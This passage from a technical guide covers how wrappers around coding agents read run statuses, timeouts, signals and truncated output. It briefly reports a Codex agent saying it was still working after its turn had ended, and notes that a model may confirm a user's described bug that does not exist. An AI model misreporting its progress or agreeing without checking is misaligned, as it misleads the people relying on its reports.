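| Somebody cancelled the run | terminal reason `aborted_streaming` or `aborted_tools` | – | `cancelled` | `cancelled` | `canceled` | The stop was deliberate |
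| The run broke | `error_during_execution` | `turn.failed` | `failed` | `failed` | `failed` | A retry may help, depending on the cause |

In the Responses API, `completed` applies to a single model response. If that response contains a function call, the agent's run is still in progress. A wrapper that treats a response's status as the run's status will stop after the first such response and report success.

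The spelling also varies. A2A 0.3 writes `canceled` with one l and `input-required` with a hyphen, while MCP writes `cancelled` and `input_required`. A gateway that checks one protocol's states against the other's strings will match neither value, and the result depends on how its code handles unrecognised values.

If a wrapper reduces all of this to "ok" and "error", the calling program has to treat every error alike. It might retry a refusal and pay for a second one, restart a run that somebody cancelled, or start a run from the beginning when it could have resumed the session with a higher turn limit.

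Qoder's *Errors and error codes*, the reference for a coding agent's SDK, lists one set of numeric codes for results and another for process exits. A run that reaches its turn limit has result code 47902, while a fatal turn-limit error has exit code 53. An expired login has result code 105, and an authentication failure has exit code 41. If a wrapper stores either number in a single field called `code`, readers have to guess which list to look it up in.

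LangWatch, which makes tools for testing agents, documents an error type for its Claude Code wrapper in *Class ClaudeCodeCliError*. The error keeps the exit code, signal, standard error text, result subtype and list of errors in separate fields. A session that no longer exists has its own error class, so the caller can handle it without searching the message for a phrase. The error text is unredacted and may include a rejected key, and LangWatch automatically exports the message to its tracing system when a call fails in a test scenario. Teams should remove secrets before storing these records anywhere shared.

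### Why HTTP 200 says nothing about the run

Many gateways and dashboards use HTTP status codes to determine whether a model call succeeded, with 200 meaning success. A server sends the status code before the body of its reply and can't change it later. When it streams a model's response, it sends 200 as soon as the stream opens, perhaps minutes before the model finishes. If the model or the connection fails halfway, the server can at most add an error event to the stream before it closes, and the gateway's log still shows a 200.

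When a wrapper polls a failed run, the server returns HTTP 200 with `failed` in the body, because the status request itself succeeded. Anthropic points out that refusals also arrive as HTTP 200 responses, so monitoring based only on error rates will miss them, and it advises teams to track refusals separately.

*Failure Atlas* contains examples in which a gateway damages a conversation while every request returns 200. Pandey and Singh found two of its five entries by running hundreds of agents in parallel against a mock gateway. For the rest, they searched the public issue trackers of three gateways, LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter, for reports with specific conditions, a permanent source and a mechanism they could explain. Of the dozens of candidates, three met these criteria, all from LiteLLM.

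One of the two silent entries is the faulty index number that merged several tool calls into one malformed string. The other appeared in the parallel tests. The system kept all conversation histories in one shared cache and sent the relevant history to a fallback provider when the main one failed. Nearly all conversations continued correctly after the switch when 5 ran at once, but the score fell to about 28 percent with 100. Requests were overwriting each other's histories, so the fallback model answered fragments of other people's conversations. Latency and error rates looked normal, and Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they were already scoring whether each conversation stayed coherent.

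No rule for reading statuses would catch this, because the run ends normally at every level a wrapper can inspect. However, the evidence is thin. The bug was in a test harness Pandey and Singh built themselves, and they argue that any gateway that caches histories without proper locking could have it too. In their abstract, they describe the index fault as something they discovered first-hand, but in the body of the paper they trace it to a public LiteLLM report.

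### Rules for reading a status

For a run with one prompt, a wrapper should expect exactly one terminal record. It should treat a missing record as a failure and never turn a value it doesn't recognise into success. For the Claude Agent SDK, the check looks like this in outline:

```python
ERRORS = {"error_max_turns", "error_max_budget_usd",
          "error_during_execution",
          "error_max_structured_output_retries"}
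BAD_STOPS = {"refusal", "max_tokens",
             "model_context_window_exceeded"}

def run_status(messages):           # all messages, to the end
    results = [m for m in messages if m.type == "result"]
    if len(results) != 1:
        return "failed: expected one result"
    r = results[0]
    if r.subtype in ERRORS:
        return "failed: " + r.subtype
    if r.subtype != "success":
        return "unknown: " + r.subtype
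    if r.is_error or r.stop_reason in BAD_STOPS:
        return "failed: no usable answer"
    if r.stop_reason == "tool_deferred":
        return "waiting"
    if r.num_turns == 0:
        return "failed: the agent did no work"
    if r.stop_reason == "end_turn":
        return "finished"
    return "unknown: " + str(r.stop_reason)
```

Only one path leads to "finished", and that state describes how the loop ended, not whether the task succeeded. A wrapper that requests structured output would also check for the structured output field.

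The function needs every message because the result may not be the last one. Anthropic's command-line guide describes the result as the last line of the stream, but its page on the agent loop says that a few system events can follow and advises callers to read the stream to its end. A script should therefore select the result by its message type, since taking the final line with `tail -n 1` may return a prompt suggestion instead.

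A missing result is fairly common. Claude Code writes no result when SIGTERM interrupts a turn or, by default, when it refuses to start for most of the reasons Anthropic lists. There are 21 of these, from an invalid proxy address to a deleted working directory, and only five produce a result by default. For the rest, Claude Code prints a message to standard error and exits with a non-zero code. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_STARTUP_FAILURE_RESULTS` to 1 makes it write a result that includes the reason in all 21 cases.

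A similar problem can occur in Python without raising an exception. An application can supply its messages through a generator, a function that produces them one at a time. If the generator fails, the loop that reads the agent's messages ends normally and the SDK writes a line to the log. A wrapper would report success here if it assumes success until it sees an error, but not if it assumes failure until it sees a good result.

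A sample function in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons returns `None` both when the model refuses and when the stream ends without a result. The return value therefore doesn't show whether the caller should change the prompt or look for a crash.

In a session with several prompts, Claude Code can answer several messages in one turn and emit a single result for them, so a wrapper can't count results to check that every message was answered. The application can give each message an identifier, and in recent versions of the SDK the result lists the identifiers of the messages that the turn answered. The wrapper should check that every identifier appears on some result. Each result also has a sequence number, `result_index`. Claude Code uses up the number even if it fails to write the result, so a gap shows that a result is missing. A prompt that arrives while another turn is running may never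 get a result, because a hook can drop it, so Anthropic recommends a time limit on waiting for one.

Unknown values appear because vendors keep adding new ones. Anthropic added the startup reason `provider_not_allowed` in version 2.1.285 of Claude Code and `config_file_invalid` in version 2.1.318. Qoder warns that future versions may add result subtypes and tells programmers to keep a fallback branch that records any the program doesn't recognize. Qoder's Java SDK reduces each result to `SUCCESS`, `ERROR` or `UNKNOWN`, which is a good minimum for any wrapper.

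HexDocs' *ClaudeAgentSDK.Message* documents the opposite choice in a third-party SDK for Elixir. A function named `dead_turn?` tests whether a turn failed or was cancelled, and it returns false if the terminal reason is unknown or absent. This default avoids false alarms with older versions of Claude Code, which don't send the field. But a caller who treats false as success will miss every kind of failure that Anthropic adds after the SDK's release. According to the documentation, another function, `error?`, returns true for `error_max_turns` and `error_during_execution`. If the code matches that description, `error?` returns false for a run that exhausts its budget.

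A strict reader can also misclassify runs. If a vendor introduces a harmless new value, good runs will be reported as unknown until somebody updates the list. This is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice and takes one line to fix. The wrapper shouldn't retry an unknown result automatically, since the agent may already have finished the work. It should log the original value so that whoever investigates can look it up.

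An application can also receive the same failure twice, first as an error result and then as an exception when the process exits. Qoder recommends recording both for diagnosis but notifying the user only once.

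## Timeouts, cancellation and signals

A wrapper that waits for a terminal state needs a time limit, because the run may never reach that state. When the limit expires, something has to stop the run, and a run stopped this way often leaves no record of how far it got.

### Several clocks in one run

The nightly job had a thirty-minute limit for the whole run, but the harness also enforces its own limits within that time. The Claude Code values below are the defaults in Anthropic's *Environment variables*.

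| What the clock covers | Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| One request to the model | 10 minutes | Claude Code |
| A response stream that has gone silent | 5 minutes without data, with some providers | Claude Code |
| One shell command | 2 minutes, or up to 10 if the model asks for more | Claude Code |
| Turns or spending | a number of turns or dollars that the caller chooses | Claude Code |
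| The whole run | 30 minutes in the nightly job | the launching script |

If an inner time limit is longer than an outer one, a stalled operation always gets the run killed without a report. Suppose a wrapper gives a run eight minutes and the model starts a test suite with a ten-minute limit. If the suite hangs, the wrapper kills the harness before the harness can stop the suite and inform the model.

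The harness should calculate each operation's limit from the time remaining in the run, because a shorter inner limit doesn't help if the operation starts late. Let *T* be the limit for the whole run, *s* the time at which an operation starts, *L* the limit for that operation and *c* the time needed to write a report afterwards. There is time for the report only if *s* + *L* + *c* is at most *T*. In the nightly job, where *T* is 30 minutes, if the last test run started at minute 24 and writing the report takes two minutes, the test run can have at most four. With the ten-minute limit, the harness would have reported the hang at minute 34, four minutes too late. With a four-minute limit, the agent could have used the last two minutes to write in `report.json` that the suite had not finished.

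Retries make the inner limits longer than they look. According to Anthropic's error reference, Claude Code aborts a streaming request and sends it again if the model's API doesn't start responding. On most connections, the second attempt has just under ten minutes by default. If a team has set the first wait to five minutes, the error can appear almost fifteen minutes after the original request, so a request sent at minute 16 of the nightly job could still be pending when the job is killed.

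Limits on turns and spending don't prevent stalls, since a run limited to three turns can hang for hours in the first. Some programs have no built-in timeout. OJamals (2026) describes a plugin for calling Codex that waits indefinitely if the event stream stops. Its `--wait` option only determines whether the call runs in the foreground. Callers responded by wrapping every review in an external `timeout`, which ended the hangs but lost the structured error information.

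The limit in force may also differ from the configured one. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code could read a timeout of `1e6` milliseconds, about 17 minutes, as one millisecond. Anthropic's changelog also lists a fix for a bug in which a message for one MCP tool call could switch off another call's watchdog, the timer that ends a stalled call.

### How a stop proceeds

Stopping a process properly takes several steps.

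1. The supervising program sends SIGTERM to the process it started.
2. The process has a grace period in which to stop its child processes, write a final record and exit.
3. If the process is still running when the grace period ends, the supervisor sends SIGKILL, and the final record will be missing unless it was already on disk.
4. The supervisor deals with any surviving child processes. They don't die with their parent, so supervisors often put a process and its descendants into a process group, which can receive a signal as a whole.
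5. The supervisor *reaps* the process, which means that it collects the exit code or signal number.

When a GitHub Actions workflow is cancelled, the runner sends SIGINT to the entry process of the current step, sends SIGTERM 7.5 seconds later, and kills the whole process tree 2.5 seconds after that, according to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*. Ten seconds should be enough for an agent to write a result, if the agent receives the signal.

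Cancellation signals often don't reach the agent. In a step that runs a shell script, the entry process is the shell, and signals don't pass automatically from a process to its children. *github actions signal handling demo*, a small demonstration repository, describes a program launched from Bash in a step and killed without warning. If the agent is the last command in the step, starting it with `exec` replaces the shell with the agent, which then receives the signals.

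*Terraform under AzureCLI@2 never sees your cancel*, a blog post with measurements from Microsoft's CI service, documents the damage a missed signal can do. The service uses the same sequence and default delays, but the task handler, a program between the service and the user's command, did not pass the signals to Terraform, a tool for changing cloud infrastructure. Terraform ended without releasing the lock on its state file, which might stop a later run. The post's remedy is a different task handler, since longer delays don't help a program that never receives the signal.

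A status page can also show a cancellation too early. *CI or CD process does not receive SIGTERM on termination* reports that a cancelled job on GitLab, another CI service, kept running and never received SIGTERM, although the web page showed it as cancelled. This is a single bug report, but any wrapper that records "cancelled" when it sends the request can be wrong in the same way. It should record "cancelling" at that point and change the status once it has reaped the process.

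### What GNU `timeout` returns

Shell scripts often use GNU `timeout` to stop a command that runs too long. It sends SIGTERM when the limit expires, then waits indefinitely for the command to exit. With `--kill-after=30s`, it also sends SIGKILL if the command is still running thirty seconds after the first signal. The exit codes below follow the GNU *timeout* manual, with Claude Code as the example where the code depends on the command.

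| What happens | Exit code by default | With `--preserve-status` |
|---|---|---|
| The command ends within the limit | the command's own code | the command's own code |
| Claude Code exits after SIGTERM | 124 | 143 |
| The command ignores the signal and later finishes normally | 124 | 0 |
| `--kill-after` forces the command to end | 137 | 137 |
| Someone sends SIGKILL to `timeout` itself | 137 | 137 |

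A wrapper that tests only for exit code 124, as the first version of the gstack script did, misses runs that needed a forced kill, which return 137. An exit code of 137 is ambiguous. According to GNU, `timeout` returns it whether SIGKILL hit the command or `timeout` itself, and in the latter case the command may still be running. The kernel can also cause a 137 by killing a process when memory runs out.

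With `--preserve-status`, GNU `timeout` returns the command's own exit code instead of 124 when the command times out. GNU recommends the option for commands that can reasonably run for an indeterminate time, such as a server that someone wants to stop after an hour. It is usually a poor choice for an agent, because if the harness shuts down cleanly on SIGTERM and exits with 0, the timeout is reported as a success.

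The `--foreground` option lets a command read from the terminal, but `timeout` then no longer stops the command's children, which matters more for agents. In a bug log from GNU (2021), a user reported that `timeout --foreground` returned 124 even after sending SIGKILL, and a reply suggested using `--preserve-status` to get 137.

### Stopping Claude Code, and what it leaves running

After a SIGTERM, Claude Code exits with code 143 and leaves the current turn unfinished, without a result. While shutting down, it starts no new tool calls or model requests, and it marks any shell command it had to kill as killed in the saved session. A supervisor that sends SIGKILL without first sending SIGTERM prevents this cleanup, so a test suite may keep writing files after the agent has exited.

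To end the turn instead, Anthropic says to send SIGINT, or call the SDK's `interrupt()` function, before stopping the process. The nightly script could do this with `timeout`:

```bash
timeout -s INT -k 60s 28m \
  claude -p "Fix the failing test" --output-format json > result.json
code=$?
```

This sends SIGINT after 28 minutes and SIGKILL one minute later, which leaves the script one minute of the original thirty. Teams should test it with their own version of Claude Code, because if the process doesn't exit within a minute of SIGINT, SIGKILL ends it without running the session-end hooks. GitHub's sequence suits Claude Code well because it sends SIGINT first.

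Work can also be lost when nobody stops the run. An agent may start a build as a background shell command and then write its final message. Claude Code terminates that shell about five seconds after it has returned the result and its standard input has closed. If the build is still running then, it is left incomplete, even though the caller has received a successful result that mentions it.

Claude Code waits for background subagents to finish before it exits, because their results belong in the final output. By default, after ten minutes of continuous idle waiting, it stops whatever is still running and drops the partial result. According to Anthropic's documentation on subagents, Claude Code runs most subagents in the background by default, so this can happen even if the run's author never asked for background work. None of the five result subtypes is specific to a dropped subagent, so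 a caller that needs a subagent's findings has to check the output for them.

The ten-minute wait counts toward the time limit for the whole run. If the main agent in the nightly job finishes at minute 25 and a subagent is stuck, Claude Code would wait until minute 35, but the script kills it at minute 30. The variable `CLAUDE_CODE_PRINT_BG_WAIT_CEILING_MS` can shorten the wait. Setting it to 0 removes the ten-minute limit, so only the script's time limit can end a stuck run.

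### Hangs after the process has died

A harness can also hang after it has enforced a timeout correctly. It usually reads a command's output through a pipe, and it reaches end-of-file only when every process holding the pipe's write end has closed it. Child processes inherit the write end. If a command starts a server in the background and the harness then kills the command, the server survives and keeps the pipe open. A harness that reads until end-of-file will wait as long as the server runs.

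*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this bug in Codex as its example of a hang. Codex ran a shell command that timed out, then killed the main process but kept displaying "working" because a child process still held the pipes. The model had only requested a command that started another process, which is not unusual.

Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 issues from the public trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered these down to 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse, then read them and found 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. The last column below shows what a wrapper would probably observe for each symptom.

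| Symptom | Bugs | What a wrapper would probably observe |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | A normal ending |
| Crash | 71 | An error, or a session that rejects every further prompt |
| Error in the output | 34 | An error message in place of an answer |
| Retry loop | 33 | Activity until a limit expires |
| Hang | 9 | Silence until a limit expires |

Retry loops and hangs make up about 16 percent, and an outer time limit may be the only thing that ends them. In one Gemini CLI report, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file, rereading the file each time, until it reached the iteration limit or the user gave up. How a problem appears depends partly on the harness. Among bugs involving unexpected tool arguments from models, 11 of 12 in LangChain were crashes, while 13 of 29 in Gemini CLI were retry loops, because Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model and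 lets it try again.

These counts don't measure how often agents hang. Chen and colleagues excluded failures that don't depend on the model's response, such as network and streaming problems, which are obvious causes of hangs. They also had to leave out Claude Code and other products without suitable public trackers. All nine hangs came from the two command-line agents.

In one of the silent errors, a Codex agent said it was continuing and would return results only once it had finished, but its turn had already ended, so the user was waiting for a run that was over. A time limit would eventually end the wait, but a wrapper that watches for the end of the turn would detect the problem immediately.

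One of the two common repairs for the pipe problem is to kill the whole process group. Electroid proposed this change to Codex after finding that the timeout handler killed only the direct child. The bug was easy to reproduce by asking Codex to run `sleep 30` in the background and exit. But a process can leave its group, and a signal to the group then won't reach it. *Avoid hang when tool's process spawns grandchild that shares stderr/stdout*, another change to Codex, includes a test of this case that launches a grandchild in a new session and gives the command a timeout of 200 milliseconds.

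The other repair is to treat a command as finished when its process exits, without waiting for the pipe to close. moritzfl (2026) proposed this for opencode, an open-source coding agent. The proposal also addresses the opposite mistake, in which opencode closed its event stream too early and exited with 0 although some output was missing. A harness has to avoid both errors, and a reasonable compromise is to keep reading for a few seconds after the process exits, then close the pipe and record that the output may be incomplete.

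### Answers that arrive at the deadline

Suppose the agent in the nightly job pushes its commit two seconds before the time limit and is still writing its final message when the limit expires. The run would have succeeded on a slightly faster network, but the repository would be the same.

In an example from GNU's manual, `timeout` sends SIGINT to a `sleep 20` command after five seconds, but the command ignores the signal, sleeps for the full twenty seconds and ends normally. `timeout` still returns 124, so the code shows that the time limit expired but not whether the command completed its work.

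Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code reported a turn as an error if the connection dropped or stalled after the model had finished its response. It now keeps the response and ends the turn normally.

After a timeout, a wrapper should read the remaining output before it decides on a status. If it finds a complete result message, it can report the run status from that message and note separately that the time limit expired, because the message is the best evidence of what the agent did.

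### Retrying after a timeout

An agent may have changed files, sent an email or paid a refund before its run times out, and a second run could repeat these actions.

Claude Code retries temporary failures up to ten times if they occur before the model has responded. Once the model has completed a tool call or a block of text, Claude Code no longer resends the request after a dropped connection, because doing so could run the same tool calls twice. It keeps the completed output, runs any tool calls in it and continues from their results. A wrapper that restarts the whole run after exit code 124 can still repeat tool calls.

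Whether a retry is safe depends on what the run could change. A code review that only reads files can run again. So can the nightly job, if it works on a fresh copy of the repository and publishes nothing until the end. For a run that pays refunds, the wrapper should query the payment system before retrying. It can also attach an *idempotency key* to each payment, an identifier that lets the payment service detect and ignore repeated requests. This works only if the second run uses the same key as the first.

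Resuming the session is often better than starting again. After a SIGTERM, Claude Code can resume the session and continue the unfinished turn, so the model still has the record of its earlier tool calls, including the command that was killed. But that record may be missing the latest effects. If a payment went through but the reply never reached the harness, neither the model nor the wrapper has confirmation, and somebody still has to check the account.

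### Timeouts, cancellations and outside kills

A caller should respond differently to a timeout, a user's cancellation and a kill by another program. A timeout may call for more time or a smaller task. After a cancellation, the wrapper shouldn't retry, since a person wanted the run to stop. If a cluster shut down the machine for maintenance, it's sensible to retry on another machine after checking for side effects.

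The signal alone seldom distinguishes these cases. Microsoft's *ConsoleCancellationManager.cs*, a source file for handling interruptions in command-line programs, uses the shell's exit codes 130 and 143 to separate a user's Ctrl+C from an outside stop, such as a container shutdown. This convention is useful at a terminal, but in CI a user cancels by clicking a button, and the service sends the signals. In the Terraform case, the cancel button and an expired time limit had the same effect on the program.

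Only the program that sends a signal reliably has the reason for it. That program should write `timeout`, `user_cancelled` or `shutdown` to the run's record before sending the signal, and add the exit code after it reaps the process. If a run ends with exit code 143 and its record contains no reason, the wrapper can report that an unknown outside source killed the run, but shouldn't guess that it timed out.

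## Truncated and incomplete output

An agent run can end normally and still deliver only part of its output. The prompt, the results of tool calls, the model's response, the event stream and the wrapper's log all have size limits, and text can also be lost when a connection breaks. The remaining text usually looks ordinary, so neither a program nor a person has an obvious reason to suspect a gap.

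### Missing input

Claude Code accepts at most 10 MB of piped input. According to Anthropic, it exits with a clear error and a non-zero code if the input is larger, so a script can detect the failure by checking the code. A caller with a larger log can save it to a file and put the file's path in the prompt.

Unreadable input is easier to miss. If the program that started Claude Code has disconnected its end of standard input, Claude Code prints a warning to standard error and continues with the prompt from the command line. If this happens when a build script pipes in a diff and asks for a report of typos, the model gets the instruction but no diff. It may look for the changes itself or answer that it found no typos, which is also the answer for a clean diff. Similarly, when an image block in the SDK has no source, the model receives a text note in place of the image and answers without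 it. Anthropic says the application receives no error.

A pipe also hides a failure of the program that feeds it. If `curl` loses its connection halfway through downloading a log, the pipe closes and the agent gets the same end-of-file as after a complete download. With `pipefail` set, the shell reports the error, but only after the agent has processed the partial log. It's safer to download to a file, check the exit code from `curl` and then start the agent.

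### Tool output that the model sees only in part

A test suite can print more text than fits in a model's context window, so harnesses shorten long tool output before passing it to the model. The limits below come from Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* and OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex. The Codex number is a sample value and may not be the default.

| Harness | Limit per tool result | What happens above the limit |
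|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, valid result | about 30,000 characters | The model gets a short preview from the start and the path of a file with up to 64 MiB of the output |
| Claude Code, failed command | about 10,000 characters | The model gets an excerpt from the beginning and the end, but no file path |
| Gemini CLI | 40,000 characters | Gemini CLI truncates the output, unless the user has set the limit to 0 |
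| Codex | 12,000 tokens | Codex stores only this much of each output |

Suppose a test suite prints 3,000 lines. The one failing test reports its error at line 1,400, and the summary "1 failed, 811 passed" comes near the end, followed by a 200-line coverage table. A harness that keeps only the first 100 lines gives the model a list of passing tests, and one that keeps only the last 100 gives it half of the coverage table. koda-core, a Rust library for agents, keeps the first and last 20 lines of any output longer than 50 lines, because the first errors tend to come early and the results late. That is a sensible default for many logs, but here it would drop both the error and the summary.

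Truncating a command's output doesn't change its exit code, so the harness should give the model the exit code separately from the text. The shell tool in open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.bash* returns the shortened text with one field for the exit code and another for whether the tool truncated the output.

Some published samples omit the exit code. In code from Vercel, a web-hosting company, the tool returns only the last part of standard output. If a command fails and writes only to standard error, the model receives "(no output)". An October 2025 version of a sample from Anthropic returns both streams but no exit code. If a command times out, the sample returns an ordinary string in place of anything the command had printed.

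In Claude Code, the exit code also determines which output limit applies. If the agent runs `npm test | tee test.log` without `pipefail`, the command returns 0 even when tests fail. Claude Code then treats the command as successful and shortens long output to a preview of the beginning, which may show only passing tests. The model sees the rest only if it opens the file where the output is saved. With `pipefail`, the model would have received a failure and excerpts from the beginning and end of the output.

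Even that excerpt may not include the end of the log. By default, Claude Code takes it from a 30,000-character window, and Anthropic doesn't specify which part of a longer log the window covers. Teams with long logs can enlarge the window to 150,000 characters with `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH`, and should check what the model receives.

Many harnesses add a notice to shortened output, but the model has to distinguish the notice from the output itself. Goose, an open-source agent, cut shell output at 50 kB or 2,000 lines, saved the full text to a temporary file and appended a notice giving the file's path. According to jeffa-block (2026), who fixed the problem, the shortened output and notice went into the `stdout` field of a JSON object, so the model treated the notice as command output and ignored it. The notice also recommended `head`, `tail` and `sed`, which are unavailable on Windows. Goose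 now sends the notice as a separate block.

A harness can also lose output if it starts truncating at a lower limit than it starts saving full copies. *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, a user's report about Cursor's command-line agent, says that the tool cuts output at 20,000 characters but saves a full copy only once the output reaches 40,000. An output of 30,000 characters would then permanently lose a third of its text. The evidence is weak because the report's test was to describe the problem to the agent and ask it to confirm, and a model may agree even if the problem doesn't exist. A better test would be to print 30,000 characters of numbered lines and check whether the tool saved a full copy.

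Search tools can also return incomplete results. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's Grep tool could shorten its list of match counts and then print a total for only the listed files, so adding up the counts would have confirmed the wrong total. The total now covers every match. The Glob tool, which finds files by name, stops at 100 files and sets a truncation flag.

Output can disappear after the model has read it. To save tokens, Gemini CLI by default masks old tool output once it can remove at least 30,000 tokens, though it protects the latest turn and the most recent 50,000 tokens of output. The agent may therefore write the final report of a long run without access to the early test results. If the user turns on summarization, Gemini CLI can also replace shell output with a summary, which may omit the failing line without showing that anything is missing.

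### Responses cut by a token limit

When a response reaches its token limit, often in the middle of a sentence, the API returns the text so far with a stop reason such as `max_tokens`.

Suppose a wrapper asks a model to list every defect in a payment module, one per line, and allows 500 tokens. The complete list would have eleven entries of about 60 tokens each, or 660 tokens, so the response ends partway through the ninth. In shortened form:

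```
1. low     Receipts show the wrong time zone
2. medium  Refunds round half a cent down
   ...
8. low     The log prints each order number twice
9. high    A repeated payment request can char
```

The wrapper's parser requires a file name at the end of each line, so it skips the ninth entry as malformed and opens eight tickets. Each ticket is complete, so the eight look like a full list, and the team fixes those defects and closes the review. Customers can still be charged twice, and nobody knows about the last two defects.

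A JSON array would have failed more visibly, since a parser rejects an array without its closing bracket. But some wrappers run a repair function that adds missing brackets, which turns the fragment into a valid, shorter list. A format with one JSON object per line has no bracket that closes the list. In any format, the wrapper should check the stop reason before it parses the text. It can also make truncation less likely by requesting a separate list for each source file.

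Setting a high response limit doesn't always prevent truncation. According to Anthropic, if the input and the response limit together exceed the model's context window, the API rejects the request and Claude Code retries with a lower response limit. A response late in a long conversation may therefore have much less room than the configured limit suggests.

### Responses that break mid-stream

A response can also stop because the server or the connection fails. Before version 2.1.199, if a server error arrived mid-stream, Claude Code discarded the partial output and reported the whole turn as an error. It now keeps what the model had completed, as it does after a dropped connection, so that tool calls don't run twice. It drops the unfinished last block when the turn ends.

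Claude Code then adds a notice that the response may be incomplete and includes the cause, which may be a server error, a lost connection, a computer that went to sleep, a missing or malformed event, or a stream that stopped delivering data. Lost connections include cases where a proxy closes the response cleanly before the model has finished. An HTTP client may not detect the problem, because only the missing final events show that the response is incomplete.

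In a non-interactive run, nobody is there to read the notice and ask the model to continue. If the broken response is in the main conversation and contains text but no tool calls, Claude Code automatically asks the model to continue from where it stopped, up to three times in a row. Versions before 2.1.246 ended the turn at the first break.

If the continuations also fail, the caller's output depends on the format. In plain text, Claude Code prints the last completed block of text it still has, followed by the notice. That block may come from earlier in the turn and contain only a remark such as "I'll run the tests next". In the JSON formats, the `result` field contains the notice, so a wrapper that saves this field as the answer will save the notice. Anthropic's entry for the notice doesn't give the `subtype` or `is_error` value of such a result. Teams should find these values by cutting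 the connection during a test run, and also check whether, after a successful continuation, `result` holds the whole answer or only its last part.

Before version 2.1.199, when an API error stopped a subagent, Claude Code gave the main agent the error text as if it were the subagent's result. The main agent now receives an error instead. If a rate limit, an overload or a server error interrupts a foreground subagent that has already written some text, the main agent gets that text, marked as incomplete. Anthropic says Claude Code also marks the result as partial when a subagent reaches its turn limit.

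One reason to discard partial output is that the caller then gets either a whole answer or an error and never has to interpret a fragment. This is often the better choice for a request that only produces text, such as a summary, since the wrapper can ask again using some more tokens. It works less well for an agent, because discarding the text doesn't undo the tool calls, and a caller that sees only an error may start again and repeat them.

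Keeping partial output can also cause damage. A response might contain two tool calls, one that deletes an old configuration file and one that writes the new one. If the connection breaks between them, Claude Code runs the first and continues the turn from its result. The model should then detect that the new file is missing and make the second call again. But if the run reaches its turn limit first, the project is left without a configuration file.

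An agent wrapper should generally keep partial output, because it is evidence of what the agent did. It should report the run as failed unless a continuation completed the response, and store the fragment in a separate field from answers.

### Buffers, slow readers and logs

Output can get lost between the harness and its caller. If the caller reads more slowly than Claude Code writes, some text is still unread when Claude Code is ready to exit. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code waited only about two seconds for the caller to read the rest, which could cut off the end of a large response. The wait now depends on how much text is left and can last up to 30 seconds.

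A caller that stops reading for a minute, perhaps because its database is busy, can still lose the end of the output. In the event stream, the lost part would include the result message, so a wrapper that requires that message would detect the loss. A plain-text answer has no such message, and if it is cut off at the end of a paragraph, it may look complete.

When a message exceeds the Python SDK's length limit, the SDK produces an error instead of shortening the message. Even a small PDF can reach the limit because the tool result contains the file twice in base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. A 393,216-byte file takes up 393,216 × 4/3 × 2 = 1,048,576 characters, the entire default limit. Screenshots also appear twice, and an edit to a text file well under 1 MB can be too long. The tool call behind the message may already have changed a file, so after disconnecting,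 the application should raise `max_buffer_size` and resume the session instead of repeating the task.

Error messages can be incomplete too. If Claude Code exits with a non-zero code and reports no error result, the Python SDK raises an exception whose `stderr` attribute always contains the same text, not what Claude Code wrote to standard error. A wrapper that logs the exception appears to have recorded the error output but has only the exit code. To get the actual error output, the application has to pass the SDK a callback that receives it.

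Wrappers often shorten text again for logs and notifications. In the nightly job, a chat notification with only the first sentence of the agent's last message would read "The rounding bug is fixed." and leave out the second sentence, where the agent mentions that the full suite is still running. In *Allow customising number of lines shown before &lt;n lines omitted&gt;*, a user of a Rust testing library complains that shortened output keeps hiding the key details of CI failures. The notice about omitted lines shows that something is missing, but the user still can't see the details.

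### Checks for completeness

An *end marker* is a record that the sender writes after everything else, such as the result message in Claude Code's event stream. If the marker is missing, the output is incomplete, but detecting gaps in the middle also requires the sender to number its records. The harness has to write the marker, because a model asked to finish a list of defects with "END OF LIST" would write that line even if it had overlooked three of them.

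To detect output missing from the middle, the sender can transmit the output's length or a *hash*, a short value calculated from the content, and the receiver can recalculate it and compare the two. A hash also detects changes that leave the length the same. Neither method can detect content that was already missing when the sender calculated the value.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seven agent harnesses, describes such a case. The task was to collect documents from participants, one of whom had sent a revised résumé and a still-valid declaration. The same model worked in two harnesses and received information about both attachments in each. In Hermes, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It later verified the selected files and their hashes without noticing the omission. In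 Goose, it kept both documents.

Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so their results give little evidence about which harness is better. The results do show that a completeness check needs a list of expected items taken from the source. In the defect review, the wrapper could compare the files the model reports having reviewed with the files in the module. This would reveal skipped files, but not defects the model missed in files it reviewed.

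When a program shortens text deliberately, it should set a truncated flag and state how many characters it removed. Several tools already do something similar. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a library that puts the original size in a header above the shortened result. The harness documented in *Bash tool runtime* reports how many lines and bytes there were in total and how many it returned. Every later layer has to preserve the flag, so a gateway that receives shortened text shouldn't set it to false, even if it forwards everything it received.

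Keeping the full output in a file is the only one of these measures that lets someone recover the missing text. It takes up storage, may preserve secrets and helps only if somebody opens the file. ToolRegistry has it off by default. If the agent runs in a temporary container, the wrapper has to copy the file out before the container is deleted. Since Claude Code provides no file path for a failed command, the agent can save the log itself:

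```bash
npm test > test.log 2>&1
code=$?
echo "exit code $code, $(wc -l < test.log) lines in test.log"
tail -n 40 test.log
exit $code
```

The model then gets the exit code, the length of the log and where to find the rest, even if the last 40 lines contain only a coverage table. The wrapper can read the same file after the run. In the nightly job, where the time limit interrupted the tests, it would have found no summary line in the log.

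## Sandbox, permission and environment faults

An *infrastructure fault* is a failure in the sandbox, network, provider or configuration rather than in the agent's work. For example, the disk may be full, or the harness may refuse every edit. The model can often still read files and write a final message, so a run can deliver all of its output on time, end its loop normally and exit with 0 even though the agent never had a chance to do the work.

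### Sandboxes and permission rules

A *sandbox* is an environment that enforces limits on what a program can reach. One common kind is a container, which has its own file system and limits on memory and processor time. Another kind applies to single commands, and the operating system blocks any write or network connection that the configuration doesn't allow.

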